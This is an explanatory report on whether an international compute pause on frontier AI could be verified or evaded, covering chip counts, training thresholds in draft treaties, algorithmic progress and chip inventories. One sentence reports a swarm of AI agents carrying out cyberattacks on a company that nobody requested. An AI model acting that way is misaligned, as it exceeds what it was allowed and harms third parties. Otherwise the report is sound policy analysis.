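# Whether a compute pause can be bypassed, and how military AI complicates verifying and keeping one

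## What a compute pause limits and how it can fail

A compute pause halts or caps AI development by limiting the chips, data centres or computation available to developers. ("Compute" means computing power.) Its usual target is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to build. As of early December 2026, no compute pause between states appears to be in force. Predictions of whether one would hold, and how a state or company might get round it, therefore have to rely on modelling, the record of export controls on chips, and older arms control.

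Proposals to slow AI often target hardware because the other ingredients are so hard to control. A training method fits in a few pages of text, data and code are easy to copy, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers. Chips, however, have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and supplied with electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives its authors' independent view and not the UN's, sets out the technical case. Frontier developers need compute, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of roughly a millionfold. Large clusters of chips are detectable, and chips are easy to measure. Governments can withhold chips from buyers, as export controls already do, but nobody can withhold a published idea. Few firms make the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures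 about 90% of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies further bottlenecks in the supply chain. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Chips can be counted and come from few factories, and the industry would take years to rearrange. But a dangerous system needs a great many chips only because of how people build AI now, and the rest of the case depends on that need. A chip count is very informative if the system takes ten thousand chips, but much less so if it takes fifty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists practical problems. A developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. States that distrust each other would need hardware that can detect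 tampering, and experts disagree widely about whether verification built into the hardware is achievable between states. Some estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

### Counting computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which means it uses 16 binary digits for each number. At 8-bit precision it works about twice as fast but less accurately.

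Developers use computation to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, has traditionally used most of the computation. Post-training then fits the model to particular tasks and behaviour, often with far less computation. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own staff. The same chips can do all of this, so a chip count alone cannot show whether developers are keeping a pause on training.

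The computation in a run follows from a short formula:

C = N × s × u × t

N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each in FLOP per second, u is the share of that speed the run actually uses, and t is the running time in seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable working figure for u. In one draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, monitoring would begin at 16 H100s and a run of 10^22 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% use, 16 H100s deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would finish that run in about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. At 8-bit precision, the speed doubles and the run takes about 9 days.

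The same arithmetic for larger clusters, again at 16-bit precision and 40% use, shows how quickly chips buy time:

| H100-equivalents | Run of 10^22 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | about 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

An inspector can also use the formula to calculate the most computation a site could have delivered, without knowing anything about the code. This requires only the number of chips and the number of days, and it assumes full use and the lower precision. For the 16 chips over 18 days, the maximum is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the figure in the example. That difference matters much more if the limit is close than if it is a hundred times higher, so the usefulness of a chip count depends on how far the permitted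 hardware's maximum is below the computation needed for a forbidden run.

### Who pauses

A company can pause by itself, a state can impose a pause on the companies under its law, or several states can agree on one. People use the word "pause" for all three in public debate, and they misunderstand each other as a result.

There have been company pauses in 2026, and much debate about "pacing". In the summer, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked governments to control the speed of frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose that, if pacing becomes necessary, the government should specify the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, and past that point reward companies for moving resources out of the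 riskiest research. They were not certain that the benefits would outweigh the downsides. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and then resumes it, perhaps in a worse position, from pacing, which means choosing a speed and changing it as institutions catch up. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice.

The best-known advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for it: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then with authoritarian governments. He stated that pacing "does not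 mean halting model training or technical progress".

Companies' own pauses have been narrow. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause did not cover its less capable models.

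Anthropic then announced in November that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the delay will last six weeks or more and that no incident prompted it. He says the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Small-scale research inside the company continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts this with the 60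 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and attributes the difference to competition. In the formula's terms, the postponement delays the start of one run but does not limit the number of chips, their speed or the length of the run. It is therefore a compute pause only in a weak sense.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection appears to concern a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and that Amodei should say whether he would favour one that bound every relevant party. This complaint is fair, because the risk of handing a rival the lead counts against an agreed pause only if the rival would cheat and get away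 with it, in which case the dispute is about verification.

US President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development, which makes US agreement to a pause unlikely. His government has, however, taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

The United States might keep part of its lead even if it limited compute alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work closely, for example by training on the outputs of US models or copying methods that US companies have already proven. A US slowdown would therefore give them less to follow. Each step up in capability also takes a multiple of the compute used for the step before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the share suggests.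 If this reasoning holds, the US could regulate without waiting for an agreement. The weak point is the 13-to-14-month estimate, which is a guess about a situation no one can observe, in which Chinese companies have nobody to follow.

In a one-state pause, the government checks its own companies under its own law and does not need to convince other governments. An agreed pause is harder because each party gives something up on the condition that the others do too, and has to satisfy itself that they have. Verification has been awkward so far even between friendly parties. thezvi complains that AI companies promised evaluators employee-like access but are giving them less, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people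 while saying that the company must go on building smarter AI. OpenAI also said, as NDTV Profit reports, that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards. Rival states would start out knowing much less about each other than these companies do, since the companies are in one country and staff move between them.

### What the cap applies to

A pause can cap the size of training runs, the size of clusters or the production of chips, and what an inspector has to see depends on which of these it caps.

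A cap on training runs most directly targets what people worry about. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate draft agreements whose outright bans start at thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Because such a cap leaves companies free to use their chips for anything else, including serving customers, it has the best chance of being accepted. But inspectors can't observe FLOP totals from outside a data center, so they have to establish what the chips were doing, for how long, and whether two runs that look separate were really one.

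A cap on clusters limits how much hardware may work together, measured in FLOP per second. It is easier to check than a cap on training runs because hardware can be counted even when it is switched off. It also limits runs indirectly. For example, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100s, can do at most about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% use. However, the cap also forbids large clusters meant for harmless work.

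A cap on chip production applies earlier in the supply chain and needs the fewest inspectors, because so few factories make the chips. It does not limit the chips already in use. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production caps.

Instead of a compute cap, Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which notes that he gives no values for those levels. This targets the danger more directly and may well suit a national regulator with the power to demand access. It is more demanding between rival states, because testers need access to the model, or something close to it, whereas counting chips requires access only to the building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever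 Politicians Are* proposes another approach, in which inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and physically examine the equipment, so that an unapproved run would be very hard to hide. That is plausible for sites that have inspectors, but it does not help with sites the inspectors have not been told about.

### Four ways to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that an agreed pause must control any hardware sufficient to violate it. The people enforcing the pause therefore have three tasks, and it can fail at any of them: bringing new chips into the monitored system, finding existing chips outside it, and preventing the misuse of monitored chips.

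Tracking new chips succeeds if every chip that could contribute to a violation goes from the factory into a monitored facility. Inspectors would follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and governments would by default refuse any transfer out of the system. A failure would appear in the records as a chip that left the factory but never reached a declared facility (one that its state has reported and opened to monitoring). If the tracking can't be trusted, the blunt remedy is to stop production, which is feasible for now because there are few factories.

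Most existing chips would enter the system through the declarations that states make when they join. The rest have to be found, and the search succeeds only if no undeclared site above the threshold remains unknown. If the tracking of new chips works perfectly, this search happens only once, at the start, because hidden sites can't get more chips afterwards. Otherwise it has to continue indefinitely. It is also the one task where a shutdown can't serve as a fallback, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't located. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before the other parts of the system, with detection falling off sharply for sites below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

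Workload verification is the main way to make sure that declared facilities keep to the agreement. It means checking that the chips did the work their operator says they did. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a heavy regime of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remain, inspectors have the chips powered off and check that they stay off. As a last resort, they shut the facility down. Better checking lets more ordinary work continue, and states are more likely to sign an agreement that lets them keep using their data centres.

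The eight proposals focus mostly on this last problem, the misuse of chips in known locations, and less on the other two. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should abandon all other work to focus on detection, where progress may be harder.

The scheme is an analysis of proposals on paper, and its claim that a regime would be technically sufficient is an expectation that no one has tested between states. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may cause problems sooner than the technical ones, and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An inspector with permanent physical access to every chip can probably establish what the chips are doing, but the scheme assumes that governments would grant that access, which is most doubtful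 at military sites.

A pause can also fail in a fourth way, without any breach, if algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, which is a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s drawing about 10 megawatts. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, 1,000 chips could finish the run in the same 29 days on about 1 megawatt, and satellites would no longer reliably detect a site that small. Developers could then reach the dangerous capability even with every chip where its owner declared it and every run under the limit.

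Faster chips also fit a given amount of computation into a smaller building. Low-communication training removes the need for a single large building, because several sites can train one model while exchanging updates rarely enough to use ordinary internet links. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail once the sites are small enough. They expect their other two tasks, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, to become more expensive as more actors acquire the means to cheat, but not to fail at any particular size.

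A pause might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test ideas, but automated research complicates this. UNN reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. An AI doing research runs inference, which a pause that caps only training would not limit. Existing models could therefore keep looking for ways to train their successors with less compute. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes targets this research, but only for models much more capable than the last, and only temporarily. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the compute threshold has to come down as methods improve. They leave open how much a ban on certain research could slow that decline.

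## Setting the limit and adjusting it as algorithms improve

Whoever drafts a pause has to choose a number of FLOP at which training must stop, and decide whether and how to change that limit as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) did both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary that serves as a good worked example. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They would therefore much rather stop too early than too late, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

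### One draft and its numbers

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical body must first have access to the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Smaller runs don't have to be reported. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any connected set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility.

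Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take either. Because they think overshooting that level could be irreversible, they set the ban slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). The gap between the ban and the unknown danger level is the buffer against better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, obliging naval powers to scrap existing warships.

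By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Models are harder to scrap than warships because no inspector can stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. The post-training limit is meant to stop developers from modifying such models heavily. For this purpose, any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, because otherwise a developer could resume the model's pre-training under the looser limit.

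The 10^22 FLOP line is roughly the amount of computation 16 H100s can do in a week at 8-bit precision and half their full speed. Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring above this line also lets the technical body test the approved models and learn how capable a model trained with a given amount of computation now is.

The registration threshold is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Few individuals own that many. States would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, recording its location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. The rule counts memory as well as speed, and it treats chips with fast links between them as one cluster even if they are in different buildings,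 which makes it harder to split a run among small sets. Armed forces' clusters count too, though the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is ambitious. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent of a run's operations or the raw number performed, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic makes a run faster without raising the number of operations it is allowed. The technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so a run above the limit is a breach only if it lacks this authorisation.

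### How far apart the proposals are

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: a design for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their FLOP-per-second limits to chip counts at 10^15 FLOP per second per H100.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
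|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Aguirre's plan and the Miotti group's *A Narrow Path* both cap training at 10^27 FLOP, but they set different limits on cluster size. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the largest cluster Aguirre allows would reach the training cap in about 290 days, while the largest allowed in *A Narrow Path* would take about eight years. The cluster limit is therefore the main constraint on training in *A Narrow Path*, and an inspector could check much of a developer's compliance by counting chips.

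The bigger disagreement is over whether a pause should ban training runs as large as those already completed. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), frontier training runs in 2025 used 10 to 100 times more than 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore stop anyone from repeating those runs, while a limit of 10^27 would allow all of them.

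Existing laws use similar compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, such as reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law applies to models above 10^26. Neither law bans a training run for exceeding the threshold.

### What a cap on training leaves open

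A developer barred from training a larger model can still improve its existing ones, for instance through more post-training. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Barnett points out that developers are spending more and more computation on reinforcement learning. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days. The draft's limit applies to each run separately, so a series of permitted runs could add up to more than the limit. An inspector would therefore want a running total for every model.

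Developers can also use more computation when running a model. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a user can have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Neither changes the weights, so neither counts as training under the draft. The amounts of computation are also small. A language model performs roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. With 100 billion weights, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand such attempts take 2 × 10^18, which is one five-thousandth of the computation at which monitoring of training begins.

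Using more computation to run a model can replace some training, but how much varies with the task, and there is no reliable general rule for converting one into the other. It probably helps most where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. A monitor can therefore conclude little from a test result without knowing how much computation the test allowed, because a model that fails a dangerous task in one attempt may succeed if given a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on large amounts of computation remaining necessary, and that reasoning models were an early sign of change. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well, which requires more invasive checks.

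Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it can skip much of the compute-heavy learning the stronger model needed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated review of the evidence from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an early example. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT, with 40% fewer weights and only 3% of the computation used to train BERT.

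When one model is distilled from another, a FLOP limit on the student's training run does not count the compute used to train the teacher, perhaps years earlier. Under the draft, inspectors would see the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse the run if it used techniques, including ways of generating data, that were not on an approved list. They would not inspect smaller runs. But distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it threatens a pause much more if someone has trained a dangerous model before the pause begins.

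### How fast the required computation falls

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Some of that progress came in jumps. They estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

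That estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on a combined index of benchmark scores, the author identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement is 60×. The author expected a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

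"Catch-up" here means reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. Critics objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time, both of which would make progress look faster than it is. They also objected that more of the later models had reasoning training. The author answered that such an estimate should count better training methods. That is only partly convincing, because a reasoning model also uses more computation when it answers, which training FLOP do not include. Still, Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who took part in the discussion, agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

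Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training that ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The data are poor, since companies often do not disclose how much computation they used and benchmarks soon become too easy to track long trends. Some estimates come from fitting lines through a handful of models, as MIRI did, a method that occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. Others come from statistical models, which may assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is plainly false, and correcting for it could make one of the estimated rates several times slower. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

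These rates determine how long a limit lasts. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP when a pause begins, and that training above 10^24 is banned. Better methods would have to cut the requirement by a factor of 100 to bring it within the limit. If they cut it by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(100)/ln(r) years. The last column of the table gives the corresponding time for a year-long run on 16 H100s, the largest set that nobody has to register. Such a run comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed.

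| Progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 did | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 6× | an intermediate value | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 16× | MIRI's median | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The gap between the last two columns is small. Within a few months of the ability coming under the training ban, a cluster that never had to be registered could begin a run that achieves it. The operator would be breaking the rule on reporting runs above 10^22 FLOP, but the violation would not appear in the chip register.

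A ban at 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times stricter than one at 10^27, but algorithmic progress would cancel that difference in 6.3 years at 3× a year, 2.5 years at 16×, and 1.7 years at 60×. The 10^24 figure was also based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If any of these rates has continued since, the buffer has already shrunk at least threefold.

### Whether progress would slow without large runs

All these rates come from years when developers' computing power was growing. Progress might be much slower under a pause, because researchers could no longer try their ideas at full scale.

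Epoch AI describes some evidence for this from another study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer with an older architecture, the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend held up to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so that figure extends the trend over five orders of magnitude. On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as training runs grow, and a pause that stopped the growth would stop that part of the progress.

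Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, likewise separate innovations that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computation. They estimate from published results that the transformer cuts training computation by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. Both of these innovations need scale, while layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings work at any scale and cut training computation by a factor of about 1.7 each.

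They then trained small language models, of about 50 million and 110 million weights, with and without several of these changes. Two techniques thought to need scale were less efficient than the baseline at both sizes, but the gap was narrower on the larger model. They were 0.67 and 0.52 times as efficient as the baseline on the smaller model, and 0.93 and 0.96 times as efficient on the larger one. A combination of three techniques thought to work at any scale was 3.5 times as efficient as the baseline on the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient on the larger one, although an advantage independent of scale should have stayed about the same. Because the models were so small, these results are only suggestive.

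In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the study's co-authors, expects hardware limits to slow progress without halting it. He guesses that innovations that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He reports a counter-argument from the researcher Tom Davidson that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

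Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, looked up how much computation was used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the threshold at which the draft's monitoring begins, and 16 H100s could repeat the work in under two hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, although some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap as low as the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or on no more than 8 H100s.

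Barnett's count includes only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed an idea at scale, so it understates how much compute the research used. But the researchers had no particular reason to use less compute, and under a pause they would have one. The requirements are also rising, by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might start to slow research. However, this figure is the total for all the experiments behind an innovation, while the draft limits each run, so researchers could do a hundred experiments of 10^22 FLOP each without any of them reaching the ban.

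Another weakness in the objection is that an innovation that helps only above 10^24 FLOP is no use to someone training below that limit. It would help a state that openly broke the pause, but it would not make dangerous abilities achievable under the limit. The innovations that make a limit less effective are those that work below it, and researchers can test them there too. Even the estimate that the transformer cut compute needs 20-fold comes from translation models trained with less than 10^20 FLOP.

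A pause would probably also slow progress in other ways. Developers would have no stronger new models to distill from, and they would lose the gains that come simply from larger training runs. Rates of 16× or 60× a year therefore look too fast once a pause has lasted some time. But Epoch AI argues that much of the recent gain may come from better training data, which developers can keep improving without large training runs. A planner who assumed 3× a year would be using a figure near the low end of the evidence.

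### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The limit can be lowered to keep up with better methods. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change it at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto, so a government that wants to keep training at the current limit can block a lasting reduction. If the limit instead fell every year unless both governments agreed to hold it, that government would need the other's agreement.

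Lowering the limit also brings more people under the rules. To keep restricting the same AI capabilities, the registration threshold has to fall along with the training limit. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a threshold of 16 H100s falls to one chip after two and a half years, and at 16× a year it takes one year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or that it would be right to try. Each reduction also makes an unregistered cluster harder to interpret, because its owner may be hiding it or may not know that the rule now applies.

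For this reason they want to slow the progress itself. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, research on how to train AI outside monitored facilities, and research on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of these topics to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

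The potential benefit is large. If restrictions cut progress from 10× a year to 3×, the buffer in the earlier example would last 4.2 years instead of 2. To get the same duration by setting a lower limit at the outset, negotiators would have to ban training above about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft's monitoring threshold.

Restricting research and better chips would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. A ban on better chips would also hold back chips that use less electricity. In the United States, it is unsettled whether research restrictions would violate freedom of speech. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment somebody creates it, even privately, but the government dropped the 1979 case that might have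 tested whether this is constitutional. Barnett thinks compute caps would have to be very tight to slow algorithmic progress much by themselves, and would probably need some kind of legal restrictions alongside them.

To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few people to monitor. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that probably a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If a well-known specialist left a public job without explanation, or a whole team stopped publishing, inspectors would have reason to ask questions, but this would not prove a violation. A few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might leave no such signs.

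The headcount is also useful only if people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that running existing AI systems could advance the field much. METR later found that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, which makes that judgment harder to defend. Interviews would miss research done by AI systems, so inspectors would have to look for it among the workloads that operators declare as ordinary inference.

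## Counting the chips and tracing new ones

Inspectors can enforce a limit only on hardware they know about, so a pause has to begin with a count of the world's AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this with paperwork, site visits and cameras. States declare every data centre that holds AI chips and the number of chips in each, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Someone also has to compare the declared total with factory records, because a state can leave chips out of its declaration. After that, each new chip enters a register when it leaves the factory, and inspectors confirm from time to time that it is still where its owner registered it.

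### The first inventory

An inspector can detect that many chips have left a declared site by checking a small random sample. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips are gone, an inspector who picks 300 entries from the register and asks to see each chip has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. A thousand H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a sample of that size is large enough for a limit at that level. If only 16 chips are gone, the inspector has to check about 17,000 to have the same chance. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and perimeter controls wherever routine visits would be too rare to catch chips being moved.

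Sampling cannot find chips that the state never declared. For those, inspectors need a balance sheet:

missing = produced − declared − scrapped − in transit or unsold

The best public figure for production comes from Epoch AI. As Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. China had another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese firms' share of the world's computing power at that date at just over 5%, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

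That total is now badly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025 that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept to that trend, buyers received about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, and the world's stock passed 40 million by the end of September. This is an extrapolation, but one later figure fits it. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure from three quarters earlier. At this rate, an inventory that took a year would miss more hardware than it counted, unless production stopped or the register of new chips was already running.

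Public estimates are also too rough to reveal a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports, and most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. It covers the five largest designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. A 1% error in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for two clusters that could each complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would therefore need the manufacturers' shipping records, with serial numbers. They would also need proof that scrapped chips no longer work, since the records would still add up if an owner diverted working chips and reported them as scrapped.

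### Known owners and unknown buildings

Epoch AI could name the owner of 78% of the stock, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it had identified the facilities for only 15%. This is because sales records show the buyer, and large buyers have many buildings, often in several countries. The owner may also not be the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Some data centres belong to joint ventures, so who counts as the owner is partly a matter of convention.

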